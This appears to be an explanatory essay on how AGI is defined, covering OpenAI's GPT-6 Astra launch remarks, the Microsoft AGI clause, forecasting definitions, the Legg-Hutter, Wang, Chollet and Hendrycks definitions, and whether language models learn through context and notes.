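OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He finished with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He had also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that nothing in a contract depended on the term any longer and that it was a "mission concept or spiritual concept". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes these remarks from The New Stack and concludes that Brockman was using AGI as a marketing term.

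OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had used those words in an interview on the Sources podcast, which Sources' *Trailer* dates to 1 September. He reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term". Newspapers contrasted the two remarks, but they conflict less in Information Age's fuller account, in which Altman also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring it would have no significance. Both men therefore thought that current models were near or past the threshold for AGI, and neither claimed to know exactly where that threshold was. They differed mainly over whether reaching it was worth announcing.

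A year earlier, in the summer of 2025, Altman had called AGI "not a super-useful term", and Fortune (2025) described a general retreat from the word among executives. Yet he still used it at a preview for important customers, where he predicted that Astra would invent new things that matter and called this "a very AGI-like thing", according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). Walsh's explanation is that the term is not so meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. This is a guess about motives, but OpenAI was preparing to go public at the time.

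Earlier in 2026, Brockman had loosely defined AGI as an AI that could do almost any intellectual task a person does at a computer, though with uneven abilities, and said he was "70 to 80% there" (R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*). This explains why he emphasised Astra's ability to operate a computer. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that he thought AGI had arrived piece by piece and that it was "reasonable" to call Astra the first.

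OpenAI's published results only partly support even this definition. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Astra scored 72.6 per cent and took about 40 minutes per task, against 65.7 per cent and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out a whole business workflow. Business Standard, which lists these figures, notes that OpenAI's launch materials made no formal claim to AGI.

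The evidence is even weaker for the Charter definition. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left GDPval, its own benchmark of economically valuable work, out of the launch materials. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version of GDPval covering 44 occupations, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that Astra ranked well below GPT-5.6 Sol on it. One benchmark can't settle what "most economically valuable work" means, but a claim under the Charter would have to rest on this sort of test.

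Other people gave their own verdicts within days. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". But in March Huang had said that AGI already existed, defining it as an AI agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero. If he was still using that definition in September, AGI arrived months before Astra. The consultancy Forrester reported the exchange with Marcus in a post titled *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. The ARC Prize Foundation said that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, although Astra had just done extremely well on its tests of unfamiliar games. Goertzel, who had been using Astra, told Musser that it was faster than him but did nothing he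 couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark.

These people could agree on everything Astra can and can't do, and most of their verdicts could stay the same.

### The AGI clause

Brockman mentioned contracts because, for years, a declaration of AGI would have hurt Microsoft badly. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the wording from then on. Under the clause, only OpenAI's board could declare that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI stood to gain from doing so. After a declaration, Microsoft could keep using the existing models but risked losing access to later ones, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. The contract also barred Microsoft from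 using OpenAI's research to develop AGI by itself.

The Charter definition was far too loose for such an agreement. In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the companies had privately agreed on a different definition in 2023. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Willison quotes this report second-hand, and neither company has published the documents. A profit threshold is more concrete than the Charter definition, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A system that only designed profitable drugs might meet it, while one that matched people at everything might not if competitors kept prices low.

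A new agreement in October 2025 took the final decision on AGI away from OpenAI's board by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would last until 2032 and include models made after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would continue sharing its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft could also now pursue AGI without OpenAI.

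Six months later, on 27 April 2026, the companies amended the agreement again, leaving the panel with no purpose. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI (2026)). Microsoft's licence runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison infers from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause no longer applies, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* interprets it the same way. ThePrint nevertheless wrote in September that the Charter's threshold was part of OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft and Amazon. The claim about Microsoft, at least, is hard to reconcile with the April terms or with Brockman's answer at the briefing.

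Brockman welcomed the AGI era in September 2026. A formal declaration a year earlier would have started a dispute over billions of dollars, but by 2026 he could make his statement without that consequence, which is one reason to read less into it.

### What the wording does to forecasts

A forecast of when AGI will arrive depends on what the forecasters mean by AGI. Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions, has two popular questions on AGI, each with written conditions for deciding when the event has happened. One asks about the first "weakly general" AI and the other about the first "general AI system". In both, a single unified system has to meet all the conditions, so a collection of specialised programs would not count.

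The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, uses a stricter definition. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute surveyed AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of prediction.

| | Metaculus, weakly general AI | Metaculus, first general AI system | Forecasting Research Institute, AGI |
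|---|---|---|---|
| Turing test | Text only, of the kind that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | Two hours, with images and audio, and judges who try to expose the machine | None |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on sentences with ambiguous pronouns; 75th percentile in the SAT mathematics exam | At least 75% in every subject and 90% on average in a large set of exam questions; 90% of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt | Better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation |
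| Learning | Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | None stated | None stated |
| Physical work | None | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions | None |
| Median date | August 2028 | October 2032 | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |

On 26 July 2026, the dates forecast on the two Metaculus questions were more than four years apart, with about 1,800 forecasters on one question and 1,900 on the other. The model car requirement probably accounts for much of the gap, although forecasters don't have to say which condition they expect a machine to meet last. The Turing tests also differ a great deal. GPT-4.5's success in Jones and Bergen's five-minute games would not satisfy the two-hour version, in which judges are told to ask hard questions.

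The institute's dates are later still, but the wording cannot be the only reason. The institute questioned different people, in April and May, while Metaculus lets anybody take part. The institute's dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100. The panel's median estimate was an 80 per cent chance that most of its members would agree by 2100 that AGI exists. A newspaper could therefore cite forecasters who expect AGI in 2028, 2032 or 2050.

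Only the "weakly general" question has a separate condition about learning, which limits experience by requiring the system to master the game in fewer than 100 hours of play. The harder question replaces this with requirements for more knowledge, more programming and a robot. A system could meet all its conditions with skills from training and never learn anything afterwards, unless the two-hour conversation exposed this limitation. For anyone who considers learning essential to AGI, the question with the later Metaculus date is therefore less demanding in this respect.

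### Whether to drop the term

Some researchers conclude that the term AGI causes more problems than it solves. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) argue that it creates an illusion of consensus, because people who use the same word assume they have the same aim. They also think it encourages poor science, since researchers can't test progress towards an unspecified goal, and that it makes choices about values look like technical ones. Johnson makes a similar complaint about the Charter when she asks why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence, ahead of care or ethical judgement. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want researchers to pursue specific goals, accept that many goals are worthwhile, and give more people a say in choosing them.

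The psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that "there's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," because different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly but are poor at planning far ahead, and their changeability explains both. If she is right, a definition of AGI that requires both the fastest learning and the steadiest long-term performance may describe something that cannot exist, or at least not in one system at one time.

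In *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* (*Science*, 2024), Mitchell contrasts AI researchers who treat intelligence as the pursuit of goals, which a machine could in principle scale up without limit, with cognitive scientists who see human intelligence as adapted to human bodies and societies. She expects long scientific study of intelligence, rather than media debates or lawsuits, to settle the meaning of AGI. OpenAI's interpretation of AGI was nevertheless at issue in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, which went to trial in April 2026, as Mint's *How OpenAI's Sam Altman is redefining AGI with 5 guiding principles* reported.

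The case for keeping the term is that its vagueness can be fixed. Meredith Ringel Morris, who led the DeepMind work, thinks people like its levels because they are practical and empirical. Biologists manage with several definitions of a species by saying which one they are using. Replacing the term would not help much. "Human-level AI" does not specify which humans, and the "continuous ramp of superintelligence" that Altman says his colleagues prefer to discuss has no defined stages. The computer scientist Pei Wang warns in Scientific American that no regulation could fit every definition of AGI, but lawmakers can write a definition into the law, as they do with "income".

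Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are most convincing about AGI as a goal for research and investment, since a company can claim to be getting closer to AGI without defining it. Writing down conditions first reduces this problem, but exact conditions can have other faults. The $100 billion test was exact, but it measured profit. One Metaculus condition depends on the Loebner Prize, which no longer takes place. Another requires a system to have been trained on fewer than ten SAT exams, which is a strange requirement for a model trained on much of the internet.

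## Definitions that make learning the test of general intelligence

Several researchers have defined intelligence in a way that requires a system to learn, however much it already knows. Their definitions differ on how efficiently the system must learn, whether the learning has to last, and what the system may use as memory. A language model can therefore do well under one definition and badly under another.

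### Reward in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed about 70 earlier definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into a formula.

In their setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. Legg and Hutter compare this to training an animal with food, since the animal can't be told the task and has to work out what earns the treat. Chess, a maze and a school exam can all be environments, each with its own rule for giving rewards.

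The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, which Legg and Hutter cap at 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros is long but not complex, because a very short program can print it. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight.

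Simple environments count for more because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An intelligent person asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10. A polynomial also fits these four numbers and continues with 58, but nobody would think a person who gave that answer was cleverer. An agent that prefers simple explanations should do well on average under this weighting.

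Here is the sum for three toy environments and two invented agents. The complexities are far smaller than real ones would be.

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Learner's reward | Specialist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same one of two buttons always pays | 2 bits | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| A button pays only if the agent pressed the other one last time | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| A board game | 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
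| Weighted sum | | | 0.34 | 0.07 |

The specialist plays the board game perfectly, but this adds only 0.03 to its score. Legg and Hutter similarly argue that the chess computer Deep Blue would have less universal intelligence than a very basic program that just keeps a table of the actions that have worked.

Nobody can calculate the full sum, because it has infinitely many terms and there is no general method for finding K. Proving that a program is the shortest would require ruling out every shorter one, including programs that are still running and may never finish. For this reason, Legg and Veness (2011) worked on an approximate version in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. The result also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and a different language can change which of two agents ranks higher.

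*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the idea of judging decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. One odd result of the weighting is that an office job, being a complex environment, counts for almost nothing compared with games with two buttons. Legg and Hutter themselves suspect that people might not score especially well compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing sensory input.

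A fixed policy can score well if it uses the agent's experience. Legg and Hutter define an agent as a function from the whole history so far to the next action, so the function can stay the same while the actions change as the history grows. For example, "press whichever button has given a reward more often" is a fixed rule, and an agent that follows it learns. An agent that always presses the left button does badly, because for every environment that rewards pressing left there is a similar one that rewards pressing right.

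A released language model fits this description closely. In the formula *y* = *f*(*w*, *c*), the weights *w* are constant and the context *c* grows, so the definition does not exclude a model merely because its weights are frozen. Legg and Hutter say they don't care how an agent succeeds, so they would accept even Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a gigantic table, if it succeeded in enough environments.

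To score well, a language model would have to learn from rewards in a huge variety of unfamiliar environments, and learn quickly, since it often can't recover reward it misses while learning. It would also need a long memory. The definition sets no limit on the length of the history, but a context window is limited, so a model with no other memory would fail wherever success depends on something that happened before the window begins. The definition can be used to rank systems, but it sets no score above which a system counts as AGI.

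### Too little knowledge and too little time

The agent with the highest possible universal intelligence, which Hutter named AIXI, considers every environment that fits its history and every possible future. No computer could run it. By contrast, Pei Wang's 1995 definition, quoted by Legg and Hutter, describes intelligence as a system's ability "to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources".

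Wang uses "insufficient resources and knowledge" to mean that the system has limited processing capacity, that new tasks can arrive at any time and must be handled promptly, and that those tasks can be about anything. A doctor in an emergency department works under these conditions, but a program that sorts lists of names by a guaranteed method doesn't, because it has everything it needs before it starts.

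Legg and Hutter call such conditions on resources either superfluous or wrong. They argue that if every real system has limited resources, there is no need to mention them. And if someone discovered a far more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had plenty of resources. They add that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a person just because its brain is smaller.

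The rat is a good argument against giving extra credit for efficiency, but Wang's definition gives none. It describes the circumstances in which a system needs to adapt at all. Block's machine has a prepared reply for everything, so it never adapts and Wang would not call it intelligent, although it could score highly under Legg and Hutter's formula. Many people intuitively agree with Wang about that machine.

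Language models easily meet part of Wang's definition, because they have limited computing power and incomplete knowledge, and users ask them things that no developer foresaw. They have more difficulty with adaptation, which Wang treats as a lifelong process in which experience keeps changing how the system handles later tasks. An assistant that forgets a user's correction by the next day falls short of this, but if its harness stores the correction, the model and harness judged together may meet it. Wang's definition gives no score, so how much adaptation is enough is a matter of judgement.

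### How efficiently a system gains new skills

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a machine's skill at a task reveals little about its intelligence, because developers can give it as much skill as they want by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited training data. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and someone who can learn chess can usually learn many other things. The same inference doesn't work for a chess program, whose skill may reflect the intelligence of its programmers. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to acquire a broad range of skills.

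This also explains the "AI effect", the complaint that critics stop regarding an ability as intelligent as soon as a machine has it. In Chollet's view, people who make this complaint confuse intelligence, which is a process, with what it produces. The chess program is a product of its programmers' intelligence.

Chollet grades systems by how far they generalise. A noughts-and-crosses program that covers every position does not generalise at all, because no position is new to it. A system with robustness, or local generalisation, handles new cases of a familiar kind, such as new photographs of cats after training on others. A system with flexibility, or broad generalisation, handles a wide category of tasks, including situations its designers did not foresee. A robot that could make coffee in any stranger's kitchen would have this flexibility. Generality, or extreme generalisation, is the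 ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and people are the best example.

For the higher grades, the situation must be new to the developers as well as to the system. Otherwise the developers could have prepared the system for it. This is hard to check for language models because no developer has read all the text a model learned from.

Chollet's formal definition is long, but the core of it is

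intelligence ≈ average over many tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)].

Generalisation difficulty is how much of the solution the learner has to work out beyond what its training covered. Priors are the relevant knowledge it had at the start, and experience is the relevant information it received while learning. The full version also accounts for the level of skill reached and the value of each task. It measures the other quantities by program length, much as Legg and Hutter measure complexity.

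Suppose that Ana and Ben learn an invented card game and then play a version with altered rules. Both win 80 per cent of their games, so a final exam would give them the same mark. Ana knew only ordinary card games and practised four hands, while Ben had studied a manual for an almost identical game and practised a hundred. In arbitrary units, let the generalisation difficulty be 12 for both. If Ana's priors are 2 and her experience is 4, her score is 12 ÷ (2 + 4) = 2. If Ben's priors are 20 and his experience is 100, his score is 12 ÷ (20 + 100) = 0.1. By this measure, Ana learned twenty times as efficiently as Ben.

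*On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) paraphrases the formula as the speed of acquiring skills divided by the experience, knowledge and built-in structure that they require. "Speed" is a little misleading because Chollet discusses efficiency in time and computing power separately, so a slow system that needs few examples would still score well. The 2022 paper observes that this makes general intelligence a matter of degree.

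A language model's pre-training belongs in the denominator of Chollet's formula, whether one treats it as priors or as experience. But only the relevant part counts, and nobody knows how much of the text in a pre-training collection helps with a particular puzzle. People also have priors, from evolution. Chollet therefore created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that rely on little more than basic notions people have from very early in life, such as objects and counting, so that people and machines start from roughly the same point.

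The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, now runs later versions of this test and has added a human pass mark. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* requires an AGI to be able to learn every skill people can learn, and to do so "as efficiently as a human can". The latest version uses unfamiliar games and compares the number of actions an agent needs to finish each level with the median for people who finished it. The number of actions is used as a measure of experience. The calculation does not account for priors, so the comparison depends on the games being equally new to everyone.

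Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels when it ran with context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize still does not call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike most of the world. This is consistent with ARC Prize's definition, which covers the skills that people can learn, including some that take months or years, such as speaking Portuguese and running a restaurant. Read literally, the definition also covers physical skills such as riding a bicycle, which would make it much more demanding than definitions limited to cognitive tasks.

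*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, takes roughly the view that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but not all there is to it. An elderly judge, for example, may learn new software slowly and still be the most intelligent person in the building. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a more practical objection, that definitions of this type are tied so closely to one class of puzzle that the tests may only measure a talent for such puzzles. It also points out that these definitions do not require a system to set its own goals. A model could satisfy Chollet's definition by learning very well when given a task, even if it did nothing otherwise.

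Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, want to abandon tests of intelligence. They found that the models that scored best on ARC puzzles were often not the ones that users preferred or that did best at practical work, such as extracting names from documents. They recommend measuring generality instead, which they define as average performance over a broad and changing range of tasks.

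They illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The engineer who trains the robot for all three sports succeeds. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter and builds a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a single quantity called "athletic intelligence" and finds none that fits all three games. The comparison is uneven because the successful engineer trained the robot for polo. Chollet would say that the robot's skill came from that training and isn't evidence of general intelligence. Their results are still a useful warning that a model can be good at acquiring skills in puzzles and mediocre at the work people want from it, at least among the models of 2025.

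### Learning as one requirement among many

Google DeepMind's levels of AGI, which grade systems against skilled adults, also give learning a place. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, include it among the "metacognitive" abilities, which concern how a system manages its own thinking. The others are knowing when to ask for help and understanding what other people think. (They have since renamed the "virtuoso" level "exceptional".)

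They call the ability to learn new skills essential to generality, because developers cannot prepare a system in advance for everything people might use it for. They also discuss a 2015 definition by the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, in which an AGI is not specialised for particular tasks but can learn to perform as broad a range of them as a person can.

Their levels don't quite ensure this. A system reaches a level by performing well enough at most tasks, and Morris and colleagues leave open whether any particular task, such as learning new skills, should be compulsory. If none is, a system with enough stored skill could count as a competent AGI without being able to learn. They clearly don't intend this, since they call metacognitive abilities prerequisites for generality, but a benchmark based on their levels would have to make learning a separate requirement.

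"Levels of AGI" is more permissive about how a system learns. One of its principles is to judge capabilities rather than the processes behind them, so a skill kept in written notes could count as much as one stored in the model's weights. The paper leaves open whether a system may use tools during a test, and suggests that the answer may depend on the task. A language model could meet the learning requirement for the competent level by learning an unfamiliar procedure as well as the median skilled adult does.

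Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, where AI can serve as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent, with the human role shrinking at each step. More capable systems make greater autonomy possible, but people decide how much to allow and may use a very capable system as a mere tool. In their view, a system that learns only what people give it to learn can therefore still be an AGI.

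### Ten abilities and a percentage

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, require an AGI to be at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), they started with sixteen broad abilities, dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and divided long-term memory into storage and retrieval. They ended up with ten abilities, each worth 10 per cent of the total.

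| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

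These results are from October 2025. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only these two models, so the 57 per cent score does not apply to GPT-6 Astra or any other current system.

Storage is the ability to keep learning new information. The tests resemble the employee's correction about the financial year. In one, a user tells the system always to use the Oxford comma, and the system has to do so without a reminder after a week's worth of other experiences. In another, the system learns an invented cipher and has to encrypt a message with it after 48 hours' worth of experiences. The system always receives the information in one session and is tested in a new one, with external tools switched off. Both models scored zero on all three parts, which cover associations, the gist of stories and events, and exact wording.

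The rule against external tools gives internet search as its example and doesn't mention notes the model wrote itself. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably exclude these too. They use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that hide a weakness, such as filling a huge context window to make up for missing long-term memory, or looking things up in a database. They suggest providing real long-term memory through an added module that continually adjusts the model's weights.

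Learning within a session has very little weight. One of the ten abilities, on-the-spot reasoning, includes a card-sorting test worth 1 per cent. The system must work out an unstated rule from feedback on each choice, and notice when the rule changes. GPT-5 scored zero on this too. A system that failed the card-sorting test and all the storage tests could still score 89 per cent.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights. He questions whether a system that could earn nine points for being fast and lose only ten for remembering nothing could be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues concede much of this. They say that other weights would be reasonable, and that a system with 90 per cent overall but nothing for storage would suffer from a kind of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total. Google DeepMind's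 2026 work on cognitive profiles likewise describes a system ability by ability. Only 100 per cent counts as AGI, so a system without storage cannot qualify whatever the weights are, and the weights only affect how close it appears to be.

*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the scores so that strong abilities can't make up for weak ones. In memory retrieval, for example, GPT-5 scored 67 out of 100 for fluency and 0 for avoiding invented facts. The ordinary average is 33.5, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers and takes a root, is close to zero. A plain geometric mean of all ten abilities would be zero for GPT-5, because it scored zero for storage. This is too harsh, because a blind professor would also score zero overall, since visual processing is one of the ten abilities.

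In 2007 Legg and Hutter raised a more basic doubt about giving machines tests designed for people. Such tests rely on the test-taker not being a collection of programs written to answer exactly these questions. Hendrycks and colleagues address this by telling examiners to rephrase questions or use similar new ones, and they keep two sets of pattern puzzles private. Their standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. They admit that a score of 100 per cent represents mastery of everything they test, and few graduates would achieve it.

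### Must an intelligent system keep learning?

Some people cannot form lasting new memories and are still intelligent. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus on both sides, to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation, but he soon forgot it and the person he had been talking to. In 1955 he scored 112 on a standard intelligence test, which is above average and slightly better than before the operation. If Molaison was intelligent, it seems unfair to demand continual learning from a machine. A reader of Daily Nous relied on the same intuition in supporting Chen and colleagues by comparing language models with Korsakoff's patients.

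One reply is that Molaison did go on learning, whereas a released model without notes or retraining does not improve at anything from one day to the next. When the psychologist Brenda Milner asked him to trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror, he improved over three days, although he didn't remember having done it before. This reply is weak, because few people would think Molaison less intelligent if he had failed to improve at this task.

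Another reply is that Molaison had learned what he knew efficiently, over 27 years and from far less language than a model needs. On Chollet's view, his knowledge was good evidence that he had been an efficient learner before his injury, while a model's knowledge is evidence of a training process that used much of the internet. This is a reason to ask how efficiently a system learned, but not to require that it keep learning.

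The requirement is easier to defend without the claim that intelligence itself depends on continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare machines with a well-educated adult, and ARC Prize compares them with anyone who can acquire a skill. Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life and could not have trained as a nurse. He was intelligent, but he lacked an ability that healthy adults have and need for many of their other achievements. A machine with the same deficit would not match a healthy adult either.

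The ten-ability score works rather well for his case. Someone who excelled at everything else but could not store new memories would score 90 per cent, which most people would probably find fairer than zero. His case also weakens Reynolds's rhetorical question about whether a system that retains nothing can be generally intelligent, since many people would answer yes for a human being.

The amnesia objection does not apply to learning over short periods. Molaison could follow a new instruction for as long as he kept it in mind. If a patient could not do even this, and kept playing red cards a few seconds after hearing that red cards lose, people would doubt the patient's intelligence as well as their memory. A requirement to learn new rules during a task is therefore much easier to defend than a requirement to remember them next week. When the tasks are short, a system can satisfy Chollet's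 formula without long retention, but it cannot fully satisfy Legg and Hutter's, because some of their environments reward an agent for remembering the distant past.

The objection also raises the question of whether a model's notes should count as memory. Many people with amnesia manage their lives with diaries and reminders. In 1998 the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who always carries a notebook containing everything he needs to know. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and should count as part of his mind. If they are right, testing a model without its notes is like taking away Otto's notebook before asking him for an address. Hendrycks and colleagues could reply that such workarounds are brittle and fail when a task requires weeks of accumulated experience. Researchers can test this claim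 about how well notes work.

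## Learning through context, notes and memory

A released model's weights stay fixed, but the text it works from can change. Most attempts to make language models learn on the job change this text, by lengthening it, adding notes to it or improving how its contents are chosen. People disagree about whether this could ever match what an employee learns in six months.

### Patel's saxophone

By June 2025 the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had spent over a hundred hours building small tools with language models to tidy transcripts, pick clips to post online and help him write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, and his main complaint was that they didn't improve with practice. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked. He found that rewriting a model's instructions didn't produce nearly as much improvement.

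Patel compares teaching a language model to teaching the saxophone through written notes. A child normally learns the instrument by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, the teacher instead sends each pupil away at the first mistake, writes down what went wrong, and gives the notes to a new pupil who has never played. No pupil will learn to play from the notes, however much the teacher improves them. Patel says this is the only way users can teach a language model anything.

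He concedes that models improve within a session. After he replaces a bad paragraph with his own version, the model can make good suggestions for the next one, but it loses this understanding of his style when the session ends. In 2025 he estimated a 50% chance that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does.

One reply to his concession is to keep the session going with enough context and memory, an approach Hou and colleagues also review. Patel had considered a version in which software regularly compacts the conversation into a summary. He expected it to work poorly outside programming, because much of what people learn on the job is hard to put into words.

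Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher commenting on Patel's essay, finds it very plausible that better continual learning will come from building on in-context learning. He also thinks that problems other than learning, such as getting confused or acting badly as agents, hold models back on most useful tasks. A co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* agreed with much of the essay but put even odds on continual learning by the end of 2028, expecting AI to speed up the research.

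The saxophone example supports Patel's argument because playing depends on control of breath and fingers, which is hard to teach in writing. But a note can record the start of a firm's financial year in one sentence. Video editing is probably somewhere in between.

### How text can change what a network does

A network uses earlier text through a process called attention. At each token, units called attention heads compare the current position with earlier ones and bring forward information from those that match.

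*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), by Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic, describes how two attention heads can continue a pattern. Suppose a contract mentions an invented firm, Quenby Farl, and each word is one token. The first head labels every token with the one before it, so "Farl" is labelled "Quenby". When "Quenby" appears again forty pages later, the second head, called an induction head, finds the position with that label and makes "Farl" more likely as the next token. This works for a firm that was not in the training data because the model's weights contain a general procedure for finding the last similar case and copying what came next.

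Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. This measure improves abruptly early in training, just as induction heads form. One-layer models, which can't carry out an induction head's two steps, don't show this jump. When the researchers switched off induction heads in small models, much of the in-context learning disappeared. For large models, they had only correlational evidence. Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2025 that learning from examples in large models depends more on another kind of head, which seems to encode the task as a whole.

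Copying can't explain everything. An assistant that hears that the firm's year starts in April, and then places 20 November in the third quarter, has to apply a rule to a new case. Another account treats the context as a temporary change to the weights, and a small example shows how this could work. A prompt gives two examples of a hidden rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and asks for the answer to 3. Ordinary training could start with a single weight *w* = 0 and take one step that reduces the error on the examples:

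*w* = η × Σ xᵢyᵢ = 0.2 × (1×2 + 2×4) = 2,

where each xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is its answer, and η is the size of the step, chosen here to make one step enough. The answer for 3 is then 2 × 3 = 6. A simplified attention head can get the same answer without changing any weight. It multiplies each example's answer by the similarity between the example's input and the new input, which here is just their product, and adds up the results:

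0.2 × [2×(1×3) + 4×(2×3)] = 0.2 × 30 = 6.

The two calculations are the same sum in a different order. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues trained small, simplified networks on problems of this kind and found that they did almost exactly this (*Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, 2023). In 2025 Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google showed more generally that, in a standard building block of language models, a slight change to the block's weights can replace the context and produce the same given output.

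This result is a mathematical identity, so it holds for any text, even nonsense, and doesn't show that the temporary update is the one training would have made. When Lingfeng Shen and colleagues compared in-context learning with real weight updates in the LLaMA model, the two differed, for instance in how much the order of the examples mattered. The temporary update is also only a way of describing the calculation. The network never stores it, so the effect disappears when the text leaves the context window.

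### Whether this is learning

Erden calls "learning" a misnomer here and thinks a model handles unusual tasks using patterns it already has from training, without really learning the new task.

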